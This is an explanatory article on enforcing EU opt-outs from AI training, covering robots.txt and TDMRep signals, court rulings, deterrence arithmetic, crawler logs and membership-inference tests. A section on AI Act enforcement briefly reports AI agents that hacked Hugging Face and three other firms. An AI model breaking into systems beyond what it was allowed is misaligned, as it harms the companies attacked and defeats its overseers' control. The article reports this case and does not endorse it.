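# Enforcing AI law when violations cannot be detected: opt-outs, disclosure duties and incident reports

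## What a legal right needs before it can be enforced

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now contain many rights and duties that nobody outside the AI companies can easily check. Authors in the European Union may forbid the use of their work to train AI models. Employers in New York City who use certain hiring software must have it audited for bias, and large developers in California have to report certain safety incidents. The facts that show whether someone complied are mostly in a company's own records.

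Suppose a news publisher in the EU does not want AI developers to train on its articles. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of text, images or data, unless the rightholder reserves the work. EU courts have so far treated copying for AI training as a form of this mining. The publisher therefore puts a reservation, commonly called an opt-out, on its website, which in principle gives it a fairly good legal position. But it cannot tell whether a developer respected the reservation, ignored it, or bought a collection of web pages from somebody who had copied the articles earlier. The website looks the same in every case, and a chatbot that knows last week's news could have learned it from many other sources.

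The authorities are not in a much better position. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they follow European copyright rules, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Until then, many developers had published few or no details about their training data.

The American legal scholar Roscoe Pound gave this sort of gap its usual name in his 1910 article "Law in Books and Law in Action". The law in books is the written rule, and the law in action is what courts, officials and ordinary people do. The phrase covers both courts that depart from the statutes before them and the wider gap between legal doctrine and observed behaviour. An observer in 1910 could sit in a courtroom and compare the two, but with AI training, the observer cannot see the behaviour to compare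 it with the rule.

### Five steps from right to remedy

Five things have to happen before the publisher's opt-out leads to a remedy. The publisher has to state the right, someone has to notice a breach, trace it to a particular company and prove it, and then a court or an authority has to impose a sanction.

Training data comes largely from crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically without a person reading them, so clear wording alone is not enough to reserve a right. The reservation must appear where crawlers check for it, in a format that software can interpret and with a meaning that the publisher and the crawler's operator share. It must also be in place before the copying, and a publisher who wants to rely on it later needs a dated record that it was.

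To notice a breach, an outsider needs an observation that is more likely if the developer broke the rule than if it did not. Write E for the observation. The useful quantity is the ratio

P(E if there was a breach) / P(E if there was none).

A chatbot's ability to summarise a news story is almost no evidence that it was trained on that story, since a model trained only on rival reports of the same event could do it too. Reproducing three paragraphs word for word is much stronger evidence, though the text may have come from a copy on another site.

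Tracing a violation means identifying who is responsible for it. Suppose the publisher's server log shows that a program took ten thousand articles despite the reservation. The log records a network address and the name the operator gave the program, which may be false. Even a true name may lead only to a firm that collects web pages and passes them on. The publisher needs the program to have an identity that is hard to forge, and a record of how the data travelled from the collector to the developer.

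Suspicion is enough to file a complaint, but enforcing a right requires evidence that convinces a decision-maker who also hears the other side. That evidence must still exist when the case is heard, although companies delete logs and replace models. If the evidence comes from a test of whether a developer used particular texts, an opposing expert must be able to repeat the test, and its false alarm rate must be known. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a test will flag about 100 out of 10,000 articles that the developer never used.

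Finally, a sanction needs a body with jurisdiction over the company and enough staff and time to act. That body also needs a remedy that is practical to carry out. A fine is easy to carry out, but an order to remove one publisher's articles from a finished model is difficult because training spreads their influence across the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The sure way to remove that influence is to train the model again without the articles.

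### The AI Act's dates and the AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. A provider is the company or body that develops a model and places it on the market, and "general-purpose" is the Act's term for models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, enforces these duties. The Act does not turn the publisher's opt-out into a claim for damages, which remains a matter for the courts.

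The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines and the powers of investigation did not apply until 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For that first year, the model rules existed only on paper. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For models already on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Most rules for high-risk AI systems apply later still, from December 2027 and August 2028.

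The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, it may demand the documentation that providers have to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* in the same edition allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, with access to source code and the option of using independent experts. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) make these evaluations quite intrusive. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach, including the weights and the machines that host the model, and the Commission may tell the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

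The regulation's list of what evaluators may access does not name training data, which a publisher's copyright complaint depends on. The list is not exhaustive, and the power to demand "any additional information" seems wide enough to cover the data. But if the Commission uses that power, it has to rely on what the provider hands over.

The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, it may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of infringement. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, or of the end of the conduct if it continued. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up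 to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission therefore cannot fine a provider for a hidden breach that ended six years before anyone looked into it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. It has also opened a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. Any person or company may use the complaint tool (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), so the publisher can at least report a suspicion. The whistleblower channel may matter more, because an employee can see training data that the publisher cannot.

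In early December 2026, the cases closest to formal proceedings concerned AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open proceedings that month. The hacks took place on other companies' machines, whereas a publisher whose work is copied for training has no broken-into server to examine.

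### The arithmetic of deterrence

Whether such powers make a developer obey depends partly on what it expects to lose by disobeying. The standard way to calculate this comes from the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a paper from 1968. Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and resources on something else. The expected utility of an offence is

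EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the gain from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction and U the offender's utility function, which converts money into satisfaction. For an offender indifferent to risk, U is simply money and the expression shrinks to Y − p × f. The term that deters is the expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of a sanction × fine.

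Becker works with one overall probability. For hidden breaches it helps to split it along the steps above:

probability of a sanction = P(noticed) × P(traced) × P(proved) × P(sanctioned).

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Stating the right has no factor, because without a reservation there is no breach to punish.

An example with invented chances and costs shows how quickly the product shrinks. Suppose a developer has a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the largest possible fine is €300 million. Suppose also that the chance of someone noticing a breach is 0.1, and that the chances of tracing it, proving it and imposing a sanction, each once the previous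 step has succeeded, are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Out of 1,000 such breaches, the authority punishes 10, so the probability of a sanction is 0.01 and the expected penalty, at the largest possible fine, is €3 million. If compliance costs €20 million, the developer saves €17 million on average by ignoring the rule. If the fine is the only deterrent, complying is cheaper only when the probability of a sanction exceeds 20/300, or about 6.7%.

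Noticing more breaches could close that gap alone, but the chance of noticing one would have to rise from 10% to about 67%. Perfect proof would raise the overall probability from 1% to only 2.5%, and perfect tracing and perfect proof together would raise it to 5%, which is still too low. These results depend on invented numbers, but whenever probabilities are multiplied together, raising the smallest one can increase the result the most. For a breach inside a company's own systems, the smallest is probably the chance that anyone notices.

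In Becker's model, a larger fine can make up for poor detection. Catching offenders costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to let the probability of a fine fall towards zero and raise its size in proportion. The developer in the example would have to face a fine of €2 billion, a fifth of its turnover. Article 101 rules that out because it caps fines and requires them to be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. With the fine capped, stronger deterrence has to come mostly from making a fine more likely.

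Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, this holds only for offenders who like risk, and it is hard to say whether AI companies do. He also notes that technologies such as fingerprinting and wiretapping make it cheaper to discover offences and convict offenders. A reliable test for the presence of a text in training data would likewise make it cheaper for the publisher to discover and prove a violation.

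Detection is hardly a problem when a provider breaches the AI Act by ignoring a formal request for information. The Commission notices when the deadline passes and can prove the failure from its own files. According to Euractiv, it would first send another request, and could impose a fine if that also went unanswered. The same 3% cap applies, so a sensible provider answers. A false or incomplete answer is also punishable, but someone has to notice the problem first.

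The formula leaves out several factors, most of which favour compliance. Becker treats willingness to obey the law as a separate influence on the number of offences, and some developers will respect an opt-out simply because it is the rule. Reputation also matters, even without proof of a breach. Customers may leave once a credible accusation names the company, which happens in 5% of breaches in the example. Losing €340 million in business at that point would add €17 million to the expected cost and close the gap. Investors may also react to the accusation, particularly if they fear that the Commission will take a model off the European market, a loss that the 3% cap does not limit.

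An unenforced right also has some value in bargaining. A developer that doubts its own records, or expects detection to improve while old breaches can still be punished, may prefer to pay for a licence now. The publisher can ask for that payment only if it has reserved its articles, because the directive otherwise lets the developer mine whatever it can lawfully access.

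## How a rightholder reserves work from AI training

The news publisher's opt-out rests on Article 4 of the 2019 directive, which permits mining, including by commercial AI developers. Article 4(3) removes that permission if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online. A developer then needs the rightholder's authorisation to mine the work, as the Commission confirmed in a reply published by the European Parliament (2026).

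Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions are allowed to mine reserved work for scientific research. Article 3, reproduced in W3C's *Useful extracts from the EU CDSM Directive*, gives them a separate permission that rightholders cannot opt out of.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to have a policy to "identify and comply with" opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 makes this duty more concrete by having signatories promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a website. Signing the Code does not prove compliance with copyright law. The Code also leaves reservations in other appropriate forms effective, so a developer that reads only robots.txt may still miss a valid one.

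The wording also varies between countries. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compares five national versions of Article 4(3). In Germany, a reservation for online works has effect only if it is machine-readable. Polish law also requires metadata (descriptive data attached to the content). Czech and Hungarian law require machine-readable means. Slovak law does not require any particular form, though courts must interpret it in line with the directive. Judging by the wording alone, a sentence in a website's terms of use might be a valid reservation in Slovakia but not in Germany.

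### Four kinds of signal

The most common signal is a rule in robots.txt. Two lines ask GPTBot, a crawler run by OpenAI, to stay away from an entire site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A robots.txt file does not block crawlers, and some ignore it. To exclude a particular crawler, a site also has to know its name. BoligPortal, a Danish rental housing website, told a court that it had not excluded the data company ReData because it did not know ReData was scraping it, according to BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData*. It had left the file open so that search engines could index its pages. It could have allowed only the search engines it listed, but then it would have disappeared from any it forgot.

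Sites that opt out by naming crawlers often list only a few. Lawenda found that between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) of these sites name only one operator's crawlers. Only 18% to 53% exclude CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, the main source of web data for training AI models. If a publisher excludes OpenAI's GPTBot but not CCBot, its articles can still reach OpenAI through Common Crawl's archive.

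The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, avoids names. A community group at W3C, the web's main standards organisation, wrote it to express the reservation in Article 4(3). A site can put it in a separate file, in the header that its server sends with each page, or in the page's code:

```
<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
```

The value 1 reserves the page from all text and data mining, whoever the miner is.

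Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in September 2025, distinguish between uses. They extend robots.txt with a line such as this:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The asterisk means that the rules apply to every crawler. The site allows indexing for search but refuses AI training. A third value, `ai-input`, covers feeding content to a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Keller (2026) notes in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* that Cloudflare's accompanying text declares any restrictions to be express reservations under Article 4.

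A photograph can also carry the reservation inside its own file. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, created a "Data Mining" field for photo metadata together with the PLUS Coalition, a group that develops standards for image licensing. In shortened form, an entry looks like this:

```
plus:DataMining = DMI-PROHIBITED-AIMLTRAINING
```

### When a photograph moves to another site

The first three signals apply to a web address, while metadata is attached to a particular copy of the work. Suppose a photographer excludes all AI crawlers from her own site, and a travel blog whose robots.txt allows all crawlers then copies one of her pictures. A crawler can take the picture from the blog while complying with every instruction there, because it finds no reservation. The photographer cannot edit the blog's robots.txt, and the crawler cannot determine whether the blog had her permission.

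An opt-out stored in a file's metadata stays with copies of the work only if the sites hosting them preserve it. Many sites strip metadata when they resize or compress an upload, and a screenshot never contains it. Metadata is even less useful to a news publisher, because a paragraph pasted into a forum has no metadata field.

A registry can recognise works by their content, without needing their address or metadata. The photographer would submit her picture, and the registry would compute a fingerprint from it, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. Before training, a developer would fingerprint all its images and remove any that match an entry in the registry. Registration would also give the photographer a dated record of the reservation.

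Developers would lose little training data to false matches. With one false match per million images, a collection of 5.85 billion would lose 5,850 images that nobody had reserved. Missed matches are a greater problem, especially for text, since a paraphrase or a translation shares few exact words with the original. The registry would also have to check who owns a work, or anyone could register somebody else's.

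In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission, the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard for opt-outs and that AI companies do not respect the existing tools. It calls for a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. In *Copyright & AI*, published on a blog of the technology industry association CCIA, Wham (2026) warns that mandating ineffective opt-outs could make AI innovation "significantly harder and more expensive", and asks the Commission to support international standardisation instead.

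The cost objection has some merit, particularly for small developers, who would have to check every file against the registry. But *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, also concludes that opt-outs work only with standardised, machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for their validity. Both camps therefore agree that a standard is needed, and the international route that Wham prefers has so far been slow. Private registries are not a safe substitute either. Spawning's "Do Not Train" registry ended when the company apparently ceased operations in summer 2025.

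### Training, search or all mining

The international work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, including robots.txt. In January 2025 it set up a working group to define a vocabulary for expressing preferences about AI use, and aimed to finish by August. The work stalled after a meeting in July, according to Keller, who works at the think tank Open Future and co-edits the group's draft.

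The original draft dealt with training. Publishers also wanted a category for refusing the use of their articles as input to finished models, because a chatbot's summary can replace a visit to their site. AI developers opposed this category, and public-interest groups worried that it could give site owners more control over public content than copyright law does.

A second dispute arose because publishers wanted to refuse AI uses of their work but stay in search results. At the time, the dominant search engine did not let them refuse AI-generated summaries and still appear in its results. Developers that also run search engines replied that ordinary search now depends so heavily on AI that they could not separate the two.

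The group also disagreed about a category for all text and data mining. Critics considered it too broad, while supporters pointed out that generative AI had arrived so suddenly that nobody could have opted out of it by name beforehand. This seems a good argument for a general category, because a list of specific uses will always be out of date. But a general reservation can cover more than the rightholder intends. Wolters Kluwer's *Third European Court Decision on the General Purpose TDM Exception Is Out* reports that in 2024 a Budapest appeal court treated search indexing as a form of mining. On that reading, a publisher that sets TDMRep to 1 has also reserved its work from search indexing.

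By the end of 2025, the IETF draft had shrunk to two categories, the training of foundation models (large general models) and something close to traditional search, with no consensus on either. Meanwhile, a group of mostly US publishers had adopted Cloudflare's terms for their own protocol, Really Simple Licensing, which adds prices and licence conditions. Keller fears that a few infrastructure companies will set the standard in practice. He has a stake in this because the IETF draft developed from his organisation's proposal, but Cloudflare can distribute a format faster than a committee can agree on one.

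### What courts accept as machine-readable

The leading case concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION, a German non-profit association, downloaded from a stock agency's website in 2021. LAION's software checked whether the picture matched its description and, if so, added the web address and description to a dataset of nearly six billion entries. The dataset contains no photographs, according to Unternehmen Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* reports that the agency's terms forbade visitors to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site.

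The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 because LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research. But the court suggested in passing that the agency's terms might be machine-readable, since large language models can process ordinary sentences. Recital 18 of the directive gives this view some support, because it includes a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means.

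On appeal in December 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg confirmed that the research exception applied and also examined Article 4. It held that the agency's clause covered LAION's download in substance, even though it never mentioned text and data mining. But the clause failed on form, because software has to be able to both capture a reservation and interpret it, so that an automated process leaves the content alone. The court relied on the German legislature's explanation that mining has to be able to run automatically, as Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) recounts.

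The court judged readability by the technology of the second half of 2021, when LAION made the copy and few people had access to language models that could reliably interpret terms of use. Open Future therefore doubts that the same facts would lead to the same result for a copy made in 2025. According to ECIJA's *Germany*, the rightholder bears the burden of proof. A photographer who relies on a plain-language reservation would therefore have to prove what software could do on the day of the copying, whereas a two-line reservation in robots.txt is much easier to defend.

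Two Danish courts disagreed in BoligPortal's case about whether a reservation written in ordinary language is enough. BoligPortal's privacy policy, on a page linked from the foot of its site, prohibited data mining and scraping in plain Danish sentences. In October 2025, the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted this, reasoning that the policy was machine-readable because it was available in HTML, the format of web pages. By that standard, almost any sentence on the web would be machine-readable. The Eastern High Court overturned the decision on 12 May 2026 and lifted the injunction against ReData. It required a reservation that "the automated processes typically used in scraping" would recognise and act on, in the words of HLC's *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*. A further appeal is pending.

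The Danish court's word "typically" matters now that language models can read terms of use. If the standard is what scrapers usually recognise, operators can keep it low by not building scrapers that read such terms. The AI Act's reference to state-of-the-art technologies suggests that these terms could count as a reservation, at least against providers of general-purpose models. But a crawler that visits millions of sites would then have to interpret each site's legal prose, in every language, and its operator would be responsible for any misreadings. The Danish court's standard is stricter for rightholders, but it seems more practical for a duty that software should be able to follow, provided that rightholders have a simple format to use.

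In a 2024 case about a news monitoring service, the Amsterdam District Court decided that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough to reserve a publisher's work. A publisher therefore cannot assume that a rule for GPTBot also reserves its articles from everyone else.

Higher courts may soon settle some of this. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the LAION case on 3 September 2026, and the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a reproduction under copyright law. Six days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to refer the case, including the question of machine-readable opt-outs, to the EU's Court of Justice. The German court plans to announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

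Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU court, has already considered AI training in another case, between the publisher Like Company and Google. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) of 3 November, he concluded that the questions about training were hypothetical and inadmissible because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He still discussed them, and found that applying the mining exception to training would not unreasonably prejudice rightholders. His opinion does not bind the court, but it illustrates how a publisher can lose its chance of an answer on training because it cannot show what happened to its articles.

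### The Commission's missing list

The Commission could reduce the uncertainty without waiting for the courts. From 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, it consulted rightholders, developers and others on which opt-out protocols AI companies should respect. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, it then planned to hold workshops, publish a list of agreed solutions and review the list at least every two years. The list would apply to signatories of the Code of Practice and other providers under the AI Act.

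By October 2026, the Commission had not published it. One difficulty was that the consultation started from a May 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office, which was already out of date. Keller points out that the study included Spawning's registry, which no longer existed, and came too early to cover Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing. He proposes that the Commission first agree on shared meanings and then let several technical formats express them. That would make it easier to translate between formats, but developers would still need to know where they must look for opt-outs.

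Without a list, the publisher should sensibly use several signals at once. It can exclude known AI crawlers in robots.txt, add a Content Signal for all others and, if it accepts the risk for search, add a TDMRep tag. But the signals must not contradict each other. If a site permits search in one place and reserves all mining in another, a developer can argue that the site has not clearly reserved its rights.

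### Who actually sets the opt-outs

In October 2026, Lawenda, a researcher at the Poznań Supercomputing and Networking Center, measured how many Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites use any of these signals. He took all domains from these countries in recent Common Crawl collections, and 3,445,751 responded. For each site, his crawler fetched robots.txt, the home page with its headers and tags, and the separate files that can hold a reservation. He then compared the robots.txt files with the templates of website platforms and hosting companies to find out whether a vendor or the site's owner had set the opt-out.

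Only 45,837 sites, or about 1.3%, opted out, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, more than 93% of these sites relied mainly on crawler rules in robots.txt or on Content Signals. At most 1.73% relied mainly on TDMRep, the protocol written specifically for Article 4(3).

Much of the difference between countries comes from Shoptet, a platform for online shops that is popular in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Its default settings allow search but opt out of AI training. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the opt-out line appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests a single update by the company. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Across the five countries, defaults set by platforms and hosting companies account for 15% to 78% of opt-outs.

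Lawenda also calculated how many of each vendor's sites carry the opt-out:

| Vendor and country | How the opt-out is set | Share of sites with it |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell shops, Poland | on unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet shops, Hungary | on unless the owner changes it | 67.0% |
| Shoptet shops, Slovakia | on unless the owner changes it | 62.4% |
| Shoptet shops, Czech Republic | on unless the owner changes it | 60.3% |
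| Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt, five countries | the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace sites, five countries | the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

The vendors have different customers, whose preferences explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that the default probably contributes too.

The Common Crawl lists miss many sites that opt out, because sites that exclude Common Crawl's crawler rarely enter its collections. Lawenda measured this gap with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. In that sample, 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. Vendor defaults made up only 30% of opt-outs in the sample, compared with 71% on the list, so the 78% for the Czech Republic is probably too high for the Czech web as a whole. However, the files Lawenda collected may undercount vendor blocking, because Cloudflare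 can also block AI crawlers within its network, which leaves no trace in those files.

Large sites opt out more often than small ones. Of the 131 German sites among the 10,000 most popular worldwide, 31.3% opted out. Large sites may have lawyers and technical staff, or content that AI companies want more. Lawenda's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, or between small shops that chose not to opt out and those that have never heard of the setting.

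### Is a default the rightholder's decision?

Article 4(3) requires that rightholders have "expressly" reserved their works. A Czech shopkeeper who never opened the Shoptet settings has hardly expressed a reservation, so a developer could argue that the line in her robots.txt has no legal effect. The developer could even identify such shops automatically, as Lawenda did from their templates.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg gives some support to the opposite view. It let Kneschke rely on the stock agency's reservation because the agency was a licensee under a contract. A platform's contract could similarly authorise it to reserve rights for its customers. The comparison is imperfect, because the agency held a licence for the photographs, while a shop platform usually has no comparable interest in its customers' pictures. It is legally unsettled whether a default counts as a valid reservation.

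Treating defaults as valid is also practical. A crawler reads the same line whether a shopkeeper or Shoptet chose it, and automatic compliance would be impossible if the crawler's operator had to investigate what each owner wanted. Wrongly ignoring a reservation is also harder to correct than wrongly honouring one, because an owner who wants AI companies to use her pages can change the setting, while texts cannot easily be removed from a trained model. However, one company's default can remove thousands of sites from the training data for a small language and make the shops harder to find through AI assistants, without any of their owners wanting this.

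According to Lawenda, the platform can opt out by default and tell its customers, ask every new customer to decide, or leave the opt-out setting off. Asking produces the best evidence because the platform can record the answer and its date. Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains since July 2025 whether to block AI crawlers, so asking is feasible on a large scale.

Even an explicit answer about AI training may not come from the rightholder, because site owners often do not own the rights to what they publish. For example, an online shop may show photographs that belong to a manufacturer. If the shopkeeper permits AI training, a crawler that visits the shop will find no reservation, even though the manufacturer has not agreed.

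## How a breach of an opt-out can be noticed and proved

A developer breaches an opt-out when it copies a reserved article to mine it. The steps between the download and the finished model happen on the developer's machines, but a publisher that suspects a breach can look for traces in its own web server logs, which record who fetched its pages, and in the model itself, which may predict or even reproduce the text.

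In *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue that an infringement is complete once the unauthorised copy exists, so a developer cannot cure it later by deleting the file or filtering the model's answers. They assume that unauthorised training infringes copyright, which is too broad for the EU, where mining is lawful unless the rightholder has objected. Their argument still seems right for works whose rightholders have objected, and it means that testing a model cannot always reveal an infringement. If a developer trains on the publisher's articles and then removes their influence so thoroughly that the model behaves like one trained without them, the developer has still infringed, but nobody can tell from the model.

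### Reading the server log

A web server adds a line to its log for every request. Suppose a site excludes an invented crawler called ExampleBot and later finds these entries:

```
203.0.113.7 [14/Oct/2026:09:12:03] "GET /robots.txt" 200 "ExampleBot/1.0"
203.0.113.7 [14/Oct/2026:09:12:05] "GET /news/budget.html" 200 "ExampleBot/1.0"
```

The program read the rules and downloaded an article two seconds later (code 200 means the server delivered the file). The publisher hardly needs an expert to interpret this and can collect the evidence without anyone else's cooperation.

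Researchers can turn such logs into an experiment by building websites, excluding AI crawlers in robots.txt and checking which ones comply. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, did this for six months. Seven AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt: OpenAI's GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot, and one each from Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's parent company ByteDance, fetched the file and ignored it. Of 23 crawlers that smaller, third-party assistant apps used, 20 never requested robots.txt.

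In another experiment, researchers varied the robots.txt rules on their own institution's websites and watched 130 bots that identified themselves, and many anonymous ones, for 40 days. The bots complied less often when the rules were stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt.

The big training crawlers did well in Liu's test, but they may not behave as well on a newspaper's archive, because a site that researchers built for an experiment contains little that a developer badly wants. Commercial data look less reassuring. PPC Land reports that TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots for access, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed. TollBit has an interest in reporting high numbers. Low numbers can also be misleading, since a new bot that few sites have excluded by name has few rules to break.

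A crawler's visit to a disallowed page also doesn't prove that the page was used for training. Some AI crawlers collect training data, some build a search index, and some fetch a page because a user has just asked about it. OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, its crawler for user requests, because a user starts each visit. Perplexity takes the same position on its equivalent, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file. If ChatGPT-User fetches a disallowed article, OpenAI may have used it only to answer one question. The article could still end up in training data if the company later trains on its users' conversations. Liu and colleagues point out that website owners can neither enforce nor verify a company's promise to keep pages fetched by its search crawler out of training.

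### What the log misses

A site can catch a program that falsely calls itself GPTBot if OpenAI publishes the network addresses the real GPTBot uses. When Liu's team compiled its list, OpenAI, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Common Crawl published such addresses for their main crawlers, while Anthropic, ByteDance and Perplexity did not.

Published addresses don't help detect a company's crawler when it identifies itself as an ordinary browser. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a protocol on consent and payment, cites a report in which Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, accused Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers" to evade websites' rules. Perplexity disputed this. Cloudflare was well placed to notice such crawlers because it handles traffic for a large part of the web and can compare visits across many sites, whereas a single publisher would see only what looked like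 a few extra readers.

For some developers, collecting pages for AI training leaves no separate entry in a site's server log. Google-Extended is a label that a site can exclude in robots.txt to keep its pages out of Google's AI training. It has no crawler of its own, and Google's ordinary crawler still visits the site for search. Apple has a similar label. The log looks the same whether or not the company honours the exclusion, because any breach happens after the crawler has collected the page.

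The publisher's log also doesn't show what happens to copies held elsewhere. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" because it covers only direct scraping. A developer that buys a collection of web pages or downloads Common Crawl's archive never visits the publisher's server. Excluding CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, has no effect on copies made in earlier years. The only trace in the publisher's log may be a visit by CCBot long before anyone trained a model on the page.

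A publisher can trace some of these copies by inserting a unique code into the page at each visit and recording which visitor received it. If a chatbot later repeats a code, the publisher can look up the visit that supplied it, even if the visitor gave a false name or sold the page on. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) applies planted codes to this problem. The method should work best for chatbots that look up pages while answering. It can trace pages used for training only if the model has memorised the code, which rarely happens after a single exposure.

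### Testing a model for one text

If the log contains no evidence of a breach, the publisher can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it as a privacy threat in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They asked whether someone who could only query a classifier could find out that a particular person's hospital record was in its training data. Some of the classifiers they studied were trained on Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

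With language models, the tests use the model's predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. For a document d with n tokens, one can average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually follow:

L(d) = (1/n) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens)

The score is at most zero and rises as the text becomes easier to predict. Training on a document usually raises its score. But a weather report written in standard phrases scores high in almost any model, and an unusual poem may score low even after training. The publisher therefore has to know what score its article would have received if the developer had not trained on it.

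Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot determine a test's false-positive rate for commercial models. This rate is the probability that the test flags a text the developer left out of the training data. Measuring it directly would require training many models without the text and counting how often the test still flags it. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and could hardly afford to repeat the training.

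Researchers have tried several substitutes. The simplest is to run the test on articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, since the model cannot have been trained on them. But newer articles mention newer events and people, which makes them harder to predict regardless of whether they were in the training data. A test may therefore look accurate because it distinguishes old news from new. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cut-off reduces this difference, but the developer may have last visited the publisher's site a year before the cut-off, in which case the developer used none of the tested articles.

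Testing even a perfectly similar set of unused articles would not show the error rate for one particular article. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one text scores suspiciously high, by accident, in half of all models trained without it, while every other unused text scores low. Testing the other texts suggests a false-positive rate of zero, but the rate for that one text is 50%.

Another proposal is to test whether a model predicts a published text better than its unpublished drafts. This comparison can mislead because final versions tend to be better written, and because other websites quote and discuss a text once it is published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still find "Harry Potter" far more likely, because of reviews, fan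 pages and encyclopedia entries. Similarly, a model trained on sites that quote and summarise a newspaper's scoop predicts the original better than a discarded draft, even if the original was not in its training data.

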